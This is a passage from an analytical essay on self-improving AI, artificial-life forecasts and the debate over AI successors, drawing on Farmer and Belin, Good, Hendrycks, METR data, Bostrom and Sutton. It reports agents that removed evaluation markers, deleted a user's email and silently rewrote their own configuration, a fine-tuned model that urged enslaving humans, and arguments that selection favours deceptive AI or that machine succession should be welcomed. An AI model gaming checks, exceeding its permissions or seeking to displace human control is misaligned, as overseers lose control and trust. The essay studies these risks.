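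The definition alone does not show that later products will be dangerous, since an endless series of new melodies would satisfy it. Sheth and colleagues recognise this and suggest allowing more freedom in art and games than in science or robotics. The argument is persuasive where a single bad product could do great harm.

Their examples from current software are less convincing. In one, an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. That was a failure of memory, which could happen to an agent that never changes itself. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This is a good small example of a system drifting from what somebody had approved.

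The paper also describes an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two must worsen the third. This is true only when developers are already making the best use of the methods they have. Moving the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers out of the agents' reach would have made it safer without noticeably slowing it or limiting its useful inventions. The trade-off arises when people have to review each new version and the system produces versions faster than they can read them. The paper openly accepts this trade-off in one of its proposals, a limit on how much each version may differ from the last.

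The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers think open-ended systems can be made safe. They ran the agents in closed environments with time limits and kept an archive of every change, which let them catch the agent that had removed the markers. They also argue that self-improvement could make systems safer if developers also measured safety. The agent that scored 1.67 is modest evidence for this, since its changes made the system's reports of its tool use more accurate.

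Other researchers use open-ended search to find inputs that make a language model misbehave, so that developers can correct the faults before release. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but argue that the same ability to discover new things can produce failures that the developers' tests don't cover.

The archive is good evidence that this system was manageable, because people can inspect 80 or 150 versions and the edit that removed the markers was short. It is much weaker evidence about a system that produces thousands of versions a day, because another AI model would probably have to read most of them. Zhang and colleagues were confident that their own experiments had never been unsafe, but they wrote that scaled-up versions could be. One safeguard they suggested is a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Developers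 who let agents edit more of the process will have to decide what belongs in that part and keep the evidence it relies on out of the agents' reach.

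## The 1990 forecast of machines that redesign themselves

*Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* forecast machines that would rewrite their own software, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did in 2025. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, wrote the paper for a symposium marking the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. Gell-Mann had asked the speakers where their work would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin answered that artificial organisms would probably emerge in that time, and that this would be the most significant event since humans appeared.

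### The argument in four steps

Farmer and Belin spread their argument over several parts of the paper. In order of cause and effect, it runs as follows:

1. Artificial life will be profitable, so it will emerge whether or not scientists study it.
2. People will at first edit the machines' "genome", the stored description that determines what the next machine will be like, usually for some commercial purpose.
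3. As the machines become more intelligent, they will take over the editing.
4. Change will then become extremely rapid, because the machines will design improvements deliberately and pass them straight to their successors.

Farmer and Belin's best example of the first step came from a NASA study group, which had considered landing 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon to mine aluminium, build copies of itself and catapult metal into orbit. If the equipment took a year to copy itself, the original 100 tonnes would become about 100,000 tonnes in ten years. They also pointed to the factories on Earth that produced Macintosh computers with almost no human labour. They expected artificial life to arrive gradually through uses like these.

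Farmer and Belin illustrated the second step with cars. A car does not reproduce, but engineers revise its blueprints from one model to the next, so in a sense one species edits another's genome. In the third step, the product becomes able to revise its own blueprints. Farmer and Belin said little about how this would happen. They wrote that it would become more feasible as machines became more intelligent, but did not explain why people would give up the editing.

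Farmer and Belin called the last step Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life, so that a giraffe that stretches its neck will have longer-necked calves. This doesn't happen, because stretching a neck doesn't change the giraffe's genes. Culture does work this way, since people can teach their children what they have learned. Farmer and Belin thought this was why human culture had changed so much in perhaps 50,000 years, while human biology had changed little.

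In their version of the example, the giraffe realises that its offspring would benefit from longer necks and does the genetic engineering itself. This combines direct inheritance with deliberate design. The design matters at least as much as the inheritance, because it avoids the brittleness that makes random mutation fail.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Farmer and Belin cited the roboticist Hans Moravec but not the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

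Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than any engineer, and it needs neither reproduction nor a market. Farmer and Belin described how ordinary commercial tools might lead to such a machine. Good expected progress to accelerate as each improvement helped produce the next, while Farmer and Belin forecast a major increase in the pace of evolution, comparable to the one that culture had brought.

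Whether Good's process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each new generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next ones take 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5, and even an endless series would take 48 months in total. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the next ones take 15 months, then almost 19, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

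### Hendrycks's argument from selection

Farmer and Belin don't explain why people would hand over control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition to force them to. A company that has spent a year telling an AI exactly which advertisements to make may find it cheaper to ask for a whole campaign, and may later give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that keep people in charge of these decisions will lose business to those that don't.

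Hendrycks argues that selection will then shape the AIs' character. Companies adapt AI agents to different jobs, copy the successful designs and abandon the rest, which provides the variation, inheritance and unequal spread that selection needs. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will generally do better.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish if they increase an AI's influence at the expense of humans, whatever the AI's motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, applies the word even to AIs that help people build more intelligent and less understandable AIs, because this reduces human control.

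Farmer and Belin had also written that the forces that create artificial life would shape it, and they hoped that peaceful uses would produce helpful machines. Hendrycks is less optimistic, because he thinks that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

One objection is that evolution is the wrong model for products that people design. Engineers can foresee a problem and remove it from every model they sell, and customers can refuse to buy a product that harms them. Cars meet Hendrycks's three conditions, yet nobody expects them to escape human control. But the history of cars partly supports him, because manufacturers competed on what buyers wanted and governments had to pass laws to make them fit seat belts and reduce exhaust fumes, which mostly harmed other people. Selection among products can therefore favour harmful traits,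 and governments can change which traits it favours.

The objection is strongest for traits that customers and regulators can see. Users cannot reject an AI for deceiving them if the deception succeeds. Selection may then favour deception without anybody wanting it, as Ofria's screen favoured organisms that hid their speed. Selection also has few versions to act on when a few companies train all the leading models, and each company's intentions then matter more.

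### The hardware estimate

Farmer and Belin estimated when computers would match the human brain's raw computing power. They assumed the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of 10¹² bits per second. Computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate it would grow a millionfold in the forty years to 2030, when they expected rough parity. In the next paragraph they put the date at about 2025. Computing power would grow less than sixfold in those five years, so the discrepancy is small for such a rough estimate.

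They admitted that their figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but argued that this would shift the date by only twenty years. At their growth rate, an error by a factor of *k* moves the date by 20 × log₁₀(*k*) / 3 years, so a tenfold error moves it by about seven years. The argument works only while growth remains exponential. They did not say whether they meant a desktop computer or a supercomputer. In 1990 the two could differ by a factor of several hundred, enough to move the date by more than fifteen years.

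Farmer and Belin's figure for the brain was probably too low. Neuroscientists now put the number of neurons at about 86 billion, with at least 10¹⁴ connections between them. If each connection does as much work as Farmer and Belin assumed for a whole neuron, their figure was too low by a factor of 10,000 or more. At their growth rate, that would postpone parity to the 2050s.

However, the largest computers improved much faster than Farmer and Belin expected. In June 1993 the fastest computer on the first TOP500 list, a machine at Los Alamos, performed about 60 billion operations per second. By November 2024 the fastest was El Capitan in California, which performed 1.7 quintillion, or about 29 million times as many. At Farmer and Belin's rate, the increase would have been about 50,000-fold. Some of the difference came from building larger and more expensive machines. Even so, by 2025 the largest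 computers had passed the higher estimate of the brain's computing power, as far as the two can be compared.

### The software limit

Farmer and Belin thought software would probably delay artificial life more than hardware. They wanted programs that could learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in situations that nobody had fully specified. They expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century if such programs required only a few conceptual breakthroughs, but thought it might come much later if they required a long series of specialised discoveries.

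Language models already learn and write programs, well before that date. They are neural networks, one of two new approaches to AI that Farmer and Belin mentioned. But they forecast hardware and software separately, and the two turned out to be closely connected. Developers got much of the better software by training neural networks with far more data and computing power, so faster hardware helped solve the software problem that Farmer and Belin expected to remain after the hardware was ready.

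### How much AI contributes to AI research

The third and fourth steps are about machines improving machines. One relevant measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model has a given chance of completing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. GPT-5, which METR added to the chart in August 2025, had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the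 abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

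Models do less well on research that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Results from inside the companies are also more modest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff give them and that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with an extrapolation of METR's chart. At an 80 per cent chance of success, the extrapolation gave tasks of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while Naam's ratios imply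 about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses, but a large part is probably because real research is much messier than a test.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed of progress more directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. They scored Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

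The rate rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI. If that is right, the rate would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

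A small experiment also supports this. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly assigned each an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The experiment covered only one task and compared the two models with each other, not with unaided work.

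AI already speeds up AI research, but people still direct the research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

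### Whether bottlenecks will stop the acceleration

Self-improvement could stall if AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, if half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of computers, the project would go only twice as fast even if AI did everything else instantly.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson concludes from METR's report that the first link is much stronger than expected. The second remains uncertain, because labour can grow while the supply of computers for experiments does not. A doubling of speed rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but the example above would also produce a doubling just before progress stopped accelerating. Davidson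 now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable.

Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Good described. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

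### Weapons that reproduce

Farmer and Belin feared military uses most, and they hoped that governments would agree to ban them in advance. Nuclear weapons had proved hard to get rid of once armies had them. Self-reproducing weapons, once in place, might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to do so, because they might be "literally out of our control".

They took an example from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*. Two sides on a distant planet build weapons in orbit, and each learns to jam the other's signals. Both therefore give their satellites more autonomy. They also make the satellites self-reproducing, because lifting material into space is difficult. The satellites evolve into a ring of hostile machines that the planet can no longer control. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each decision makes military sense at the time.

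No army is known to have robots that reproduce, but governments have probably used self-copying software as a weapon. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and spread to computers far outside it. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In 2017 NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The White House put the damage at more than ten billion dollars.

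These cases support only part of the warning. The attackers could not recall the copies, but neither program evolved, and defenders could remove both from their machines. Stuxnet also contained a date after which it would stop spreading. Every copy kept that date because Stuxnet copied itself exactly, whereas Askenazi's self-destruct instruction had disappeared through mutation.

### Which parts have held up

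| Farmer and Belin's claim | Score in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Profit will bring artificial life whether or not anyone studies it | Borne out for AI, undecided for machines that reproduce | Companies built AI to sell, mostly without drawing on artificial life |
| People will edit the genome first | Borne out | Developers choose each model's design and training |
| The machines will take over the editing | Undecided | AI does much of the work, but people decide what to pursue |
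| Change will then accelerate | Undecided | Progress has sped up, but people still direct the research |
| Hardware will match the brain by about 2025 | Borne out, roughly | The largest computers grew faster than predicted |
| Software is the harder limit | Undecided | Better hardware produced much of the better software |
| Artificial life will emerge fully by mid-century | Undecided | The date is more than twenty years away |
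| Reproducing weapons may be impossible to dismantle | Undecided | Only software weapons have reproduced so far |
| The machines' genome will be easy to modify | Wrong so far | Developers cannot predict the effect of changing most weights |

Farmer and Belin wrote that scientists would soon read DNA easily but would struggle to predict the effect of changing it, because genes act together. They expected a machine's genome to be easier to work with. But in this respect a language model's weights are more like DNA than a blueprint. A computer can read and alter every weight, but nobody knows what most of them do. Developers mostly change a model by training it again. An AI redesigning itself faces the same difficulty, and for now it can edit the code around its weights far more precisely than the weights themselves.

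Reproduction also proved unnecessary for powerful AI. Companies train a model once and copy it onto as many computers as they need. Good's argument fits this history better, because his machine only has to design its successor. Reproduction still matters for control, because a company can't switch off copies that a model has made of itself on other people's computers.

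## Whether humans should accept artificial successors

Farmer and Belin wanted to prevent weapons that could reproduce themselves, but they did not think humans had to remain in charge of everything forever. Near the end of their 1990 forecast, they suggested that humans might be the first species to create its own successor. The successors might be "cold and malevolent" if people failed as creators, or "glorious, enlightened creatures" far wiser than humans if people succeeded. They wrote that shunning artificial life without thinking harder about it showed "a shallow anthropocentrism".

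Around 1990, several prominent people in artificial life thought it would be natural for artificial beings to replace humans as the dominant form of life or intelligence, and some looked forward to it. Later alignment researchers mostly saw this succession as a disaster they should prevent.

### The argument from evolution

Gell-Mann had asked the speakers at his symposium to discuss the dangers of "human tribalism" and the preservation of biological and cultural diversity. Farmer and Belin turned both requests into arguments for artificial life. They associated hostility to artificial successors with the old vanity that put humans at the centre of the universe, and they pointed out that people could now create diversity as well as preserve it. They argued that evolution will eventually replace humans, since no species has lasted for ever, and thought future beings might remember humanity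 mainly for what it gave rise to.

Every species ends, so people should expect humanity to end too, but it doesn't follow that they should want it to. Every person dies, and nobody concludes that it is fine to hasten anyone's death. The charge of anthropocentrism also doesn't apply to many of the people it was aimed at. It fits someone who values humans simply for being human, but not someone who values love, curiosity and pleasure wherever they occur, and who would welcome a machine that had them and dread one that didn't.

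Farmer and Belin admitted that even success would be painful. They compared it to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which the world's children become telepathic and grow so far beyond their parents that they become strangers. The parents feel both glory and sadness. The novel is much bleaker than this summary, because the parents have no more children, humanity dies out, and the transformed children destroy the Earth as they leave.

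### Moravec's genetic takeover

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar case at the 1987 workshop. He published it in the proceedings as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (Moravec, 1989). He took the idea of a genetic takeover from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who also spoke at the workshop. Cairns-Smith thought that the first replicators on Earth were clay crystals, which copied their own imperfections, and that organic molecules later displaced them.

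Moravec thought that culture was taking over from human genes in the same way. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that people depend on a huge store of information outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needed living humans to maintain it, he wrote, but machines were doing more of that work each year. He predicted that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, completing the takeover.

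Most scientists have not accepted the clay hypothesis. Moravec's argument doesn't depend on it, but the comparison makes the change sound more routine than it would be. Humans, unlike clay crystals, have an interest in whether they are displaced, and someone would have to consider what happens to them afterwards.

Yaeger noted Moravec's estimate that computers would reach human-level intelligence in 20 to 50 years, or between 2007 and 2037, depending on whether the computer was a supercomputer or a Macintosh. At the 1990 conference, Kelly heard a neurobiologist who studied the retina tell another speaker that Moravec's projections rested on shoddy work about the eye and greatly underestimated animal brains. The other speaker said he had a plane to catch, and nobody else answered her. Her objection was fair, but it concerns when machines might take over rather than whether people should welcome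 it.

Moravec welcomed the prospect of robot successors. Platt reported in an October 1995 *Wired* profile that Moravec expected robots to displace humans as the dominant form of life and was not worried, because the robots would love us. Moravec also asked whether anyone really wanted more millennia of the same human soap opera. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said he saw "no alternative but retirement" for humanity, and that the trick was to handle it gracefully. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he proposed paying for this retirement by taxing fully automated companies.

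The safety of a pension depends on the retired person's claim on whoever pays it. Elderly people have votes, savings, laws and children who love them to support that claim. In Moravec's future, machines would produce nearly everything, so humans would depend on the machines' affection or on laws that the machines continued to respect. He was more confident in both than his argument justified.

### Langton's question

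Langton was less sure of the answer. In his 1988 article, he wrote that after 3.5 billion years, evolution had produced an organism that could copy, alter or replace its own genes. He thought one major stage in the history of life was ending and another beginning. He also asked why only processes made of one kind of material should have a right to exist, a question that seems to favour making room for artificial beings.

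According to Kelly, Langton asked the closing panel of the 1990 conference what niche humans would have once machines were super-intelligent and super-efficient. "Do we want machines, or do we want us?" he asked. Mark Pauline, an artist who staged battles between home-made machines, replied that humans would acquire artificial abilities while machines acquired biological intelligence. He thought this would make the confrontation between them even less morally clear.

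Farmer complained at the same conference that the film of *Frankenstein* was an albatross around the field's neck. Langton answered that the book was great and should be required reading for everyone studying artificial life. The film and the book differ on the creator's responsibility. In the 1931 film, an assistant steals an abnormal brain and the creature is dangerous from the start, whereas in Mary Shelley's novel the creature turns to murder after its maker abandons it. The novel's version fits what Langton had written in 1988 about answering for the consequences of creating life, but it leaves open whether a responsible creator should let the creature take over.

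### De Garis expects a war

Hugo de Garis, who later worked at ATR, the Kyoto laboratory where Ray ran the network version of Tierra, thought people would fight over Langton's question. In an essay he wrote in May 1989, he predicted that the main political issue of the twenty-first century would be whether humans or "artilects", his word for artificial intellects, should be the dominant species.

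He imagined two factions, the Cosmists and the Terras. The Cosmists would want to build artilects and let them evolve freely. They would argue that humanity could begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing to do so would be a crime on a cosmic scale. The Terras would answer that no achievement could justify risking human survival. De Garis doubted that a ban would hold without a world government to enforce it, because each military power would fear that the other side was building smarter soldiers. He considered sending the Cosmists to build their machines on a distant planet, but realized that the machines might come back.

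De Garis did not expect intelligence to make artilects kind. Humans kill mosquitoes and cattle without much hesitation, and artilects might think of humans the same way. He also doubted that a moral code installed at the beginning would last. Any mind has top-level standards by which it judges everything else, and a machine that changes those standards has nothing higher by which to judge whether the change is an improvement. De Garis suspected that survival would be the only test left, as in biology, and that sympathy for humans might not pass it.

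Steve Omohundro gave the usual reply in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A machine that plans its changes will judge them by its current goals. If its goal is to protect humans, it can foresee that a version without that goal would protect them less, so it won't make the change. On this view goals tend to persist, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the designers got them right. De Garis's worry still applies if machines alter themselves at random, as he assumed, or if many versions compete and the ones that spread best replace the others.

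### Whether intelligence brings wisdom

The hope for good successors rests partly on the idea that greater intelligence tends to bring wiser conduct. Farmer and Belin wrote cautiously that machines capable of intellectual feats beyond human dreams "might" behave in enlightened ways that lower forms of life, such as humans, could not conceive of. If this were certain, succession would be an easy choice, because people would only have to build the most intelligent machine they could and let it take over.

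The philosopher Nick Bostrom denied that intelligence offers any such guarantee. His orthogonality thesis, which he named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant, roughly, skill in working out how to achieve a goal. For example, a chess program looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one with the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as deeply for ways to lose.

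Some philosophers reply that moral truths exist and that any fully rational being who understood them would act on them. On this view, a superintelligent machine would be good because it would be rational. Bostrom answered that a machine could be superb at planning and prediction without being rational in this sense. Such a machine could still be dangerous, even if a philosopher refused to call it intelligent.

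Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that warnings about AI use the word "intelligence" in two ways. In the claim that machines will surpass humans at everything, it means a general ability, which ought to include thinking about whether a goal is worth having. In the claim that such machines might pursue any goal, it means only skill at reaching goals. This is a good objection to the idea of a highly intelligent machine that never examines its goals. It is less reassuring about what the machine would conclude, because a mind has to examine its goals using the values it already has, and thoughtful people who do this all their lives still disagree.

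The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, so it leaves open which are likely. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, rather than choosing at random from all possible minds. It would be surprising if the models absorbed none of the values in that writing.

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), supports both sides. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. A little training had made a capable model hostile, so its earlier decency had not come from its capability. But the bad traits appeared together,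 which suggests that good traits may also appear together and that a successor's character need not be random.

None of this rules out the possibility, but it does make intelligence alone a poor reason to trust a successor, and much depends on how people make it.

If a machine's behaviour were too enlightened for humans to conceive of, they couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it was wise or malevolent, because they wouldn't understand why it was acting that way. They would have to judge the machine earlier, while they could still follow what it was doing.

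### Innate drives and the alignment problem

Besides intelligence, Farmer and Belin considered the motives humans would give artificial organisms. They wrote in the same pages that humans would shape these "innate drives", "at the outset, at least", and that machines built for war might grow even more hostile than their human ancestors.

This comes close to the alignment problem because it treats motives as separate from abilities and as influenced by the makers, whose influence might not last. It also fits the orthogonality thesis better than the hope about enlightenment does, because it makes a successor's character depend on what its creators did.

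The main difference is that Farmer and Belin worried about people choosing bad purposes, above all military ones, while alignment researchers worry that even a machine built for a good purpose won't acquire suitable drives. Farmer and Belin seem to have assumed that it would. Sims wanted his creatures to walk, but he got towers that fell over. Developers of language models likewise reward behaviour and hope that it comes from the motive they intended.

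Farmer and Belin expected machines to take over the editing of their own genomes, which made the problem harder in another way. A good drive would then have to survive many rounds of redesign by beings more intelligent than the people who created it. They discussed good drives and self-redesign a few pages apart but did not connect them. De Garis, who had much less hope of a solution, saw the connection more clearly.

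### Helmreich among the researchers

In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich spent several months at the Santa Fe Institute to find out why such ideas seemed natural to the artificial life researchers who held them. He studied the researchers as a community, living among them, interviewing Langton, Ray, Holland and others, and examining their programs. He published the results in 1998 as *Silicon Second Nature*.

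According to Hayles's summary in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, he found that many of the researchers used the word "world" for any complete, closed system in which simple low-level laws give rise to complicated behaviour. Several thought that the real world was mathematical at bottom. For someone who believes this, a simulation is a small world of the same kind as the real one, and it is easy to regard a model of life as life itself.

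Helmreich also noticed how the researchers spoke of creation. Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Silicon Second Nature*, mentions biblical-sounding creation imagery and the American frontier spirit. Some researchers saw themselves as evolution's vanguard, with a mission to colonise new realms with their offspring. Others were atheists but seemed to embrace the field as a sort of religion. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife*, Helmreich argued that the life the researchers created reflected their own ideas about gender, kinship, race and economics.

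Some readers thought Helmreich went too far. *Silicon Second Nature* (2001), a mostly hostile review, took him to be claiming that bias polluted everything the researchers did because nearly all of them were white, Western, middle-class men. He also did his fieldwork mainly at one institute. In another ethnography of artificial life researchers, Lars Risan found that they often put quotation marks around a word such as "brain" when they applied it to a robot, sometimes drawing the marks in the air, so they evidently knew they were using a comparison.

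Helmreich's evidence mainly weakens the claim that succession is the natural order, which Farmer and Belin presented as a neutral fact about evolution. If researchers chose that story partly because it gave them an important part in it, other people may reasonably want a different one. The evidence doesn't show that the prediction is false, because machines might replace humans even if everyone who predicted it had been raised on frontier stories.

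*Life Is a Verb*, Helmreich's 2007 review essay for the field's own journal, described a shift among cultural scholars from criticising artificial life to conversing with it.

### Hayles on the stories told about Tierra

Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, interviewed Ray and closely studied how people described his program. She distinguished three levels of story. The first is about the organisms, the second about what the field can offer biology, and the third about the future of humans and their "silicon cousins".

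Her best example of the first is a video that the Santa Fe Institute made in 1992. It shows lightning flickering over a landscape inside a computer, where creatures like stylised ants appear and multiply. A death's head represents Tierra's reaper routine. Ray saw a bar chart on his screen. Words such as "mother", "daughter" and "parasite" had already turned the chart into a story with characters, and the video showed those characters with bodies.

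At the third level, Hayles objected to the idea that people must either fight intelligent machines or join them by becoming computers themselves. That idea assumes that processing information is what matters most about life, which would make machines that do it faster humanity's natural heirs. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, was keen on joining them. In a lecture in Japan in the mid-1990s, he said that arms and legs were trivial and that a person's data might one day be stored on a disk and switched on again thousands of years later. Hayles thought people didn't have to accept either option, because both ignore the fact that a human mind belongs to a living body.

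This is a strong answer to Moravec's idea that machines would carry on what matters about us, but it is weaker as protection against being replaced. A company can replace its staff with software, and an army its soldiers, whatever anyone believes about the nature of mind.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis in the early 2000s, objected more bluntly. It found the enthusiasm of those who predicted humanity's end more remarkable than the prediction itself.

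### Defenders and opponents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. His reasons were that no single authority runs the world or speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He saw succession as a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that replicate to things that somebody designs, and thought people could choose to be proud of it as they are of their children.

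Sutton's first step, that no single authority governs the world, is his strongest, and de Garis had relied on it too. But the world can still agree on limits without such an authority, as it has for some weapons. Sutton's pride in artificial successors also needs a separate argument, as Farmer and Belin's did, because parents are usually proud of children who turned out well.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, makes that condition explicit. In June 2025 he held a gathering in San Francisco about what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. Nobody now knows how to test whether an AI meets this standard. Faggella wants governments to coordinate so that a race between companies doesn't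 produce an unworthy successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that current methods would almost certainly fail this test. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so a superintelligence would end up with strange preferences that nobody intended and would kill everyone in pursuit of them. They object to those preferences rather than to the machine's not being human. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky had written that a good future might look very alien, but that leaving out even one part of what people value could ruin it. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom might replay its single best experience forever. He could accept the "glorious, enlightened creatures" as successors, but he doesn't believe anyone is about to build them.

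Others would keep humans in charge even if the machines were good. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in November 2025 for a "humanist superintelligence" that always serves people. Defenders of succession sometimes call this attitude speciesist, as Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk about ten years earlier. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge of speciesism in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. He thought the proper question for a human who agreed with them would be "Which side are you on?" Such loyalty can explain why people don't have to prove they are more valuable than their successors before they are allowed to go on existing, though it can't show that they are more valuable.

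In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggested that the idea spreads partly because it relieves a painful tension for people who build AI or see no way to stop it, who would rather think of themselves as parents of something wonderful than as participants in a catastrophe. As with Helmreich's findings, this is a reason to examine the arguments more carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

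*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) had already described how succession could happen without anybody choosing it. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As machines supply more of these, people could lose influence without any rebellion. This is the weak point in Moravec's retirement plan, because the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, would have less and less reason to keep paying for it.

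Farmer, Belin and Moravec did not propose asking the people the machines would replace. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with many others, signed an October 2025 open statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Even a safe successor would not meet the second condition if most people didn't want one.

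Anthropic took a more permissive position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company expects to let AI systems act more independently as people find better reasons to trust them, but it considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, which it wants to avoid now. Bostrom pointed out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes, and that superintelligence might prevent this, so delay could mean more deaths. That is a reason to want very capable machines soon, but they could cure diseases without being given control of the Earth. If they proved to be the creatures Farmer and Belin hoped for, people could still give them control later.

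## How artificial-life ideas did and did not reach AI safety research

Farmer and Belin wrote about the innate drives of machines that redesign themselves ten years before Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded an institute to work on the problem. AI safety researchers may have taken such arguments from artificial life or developed them independently, or researchers in both fields may have drawn on the same older writers.

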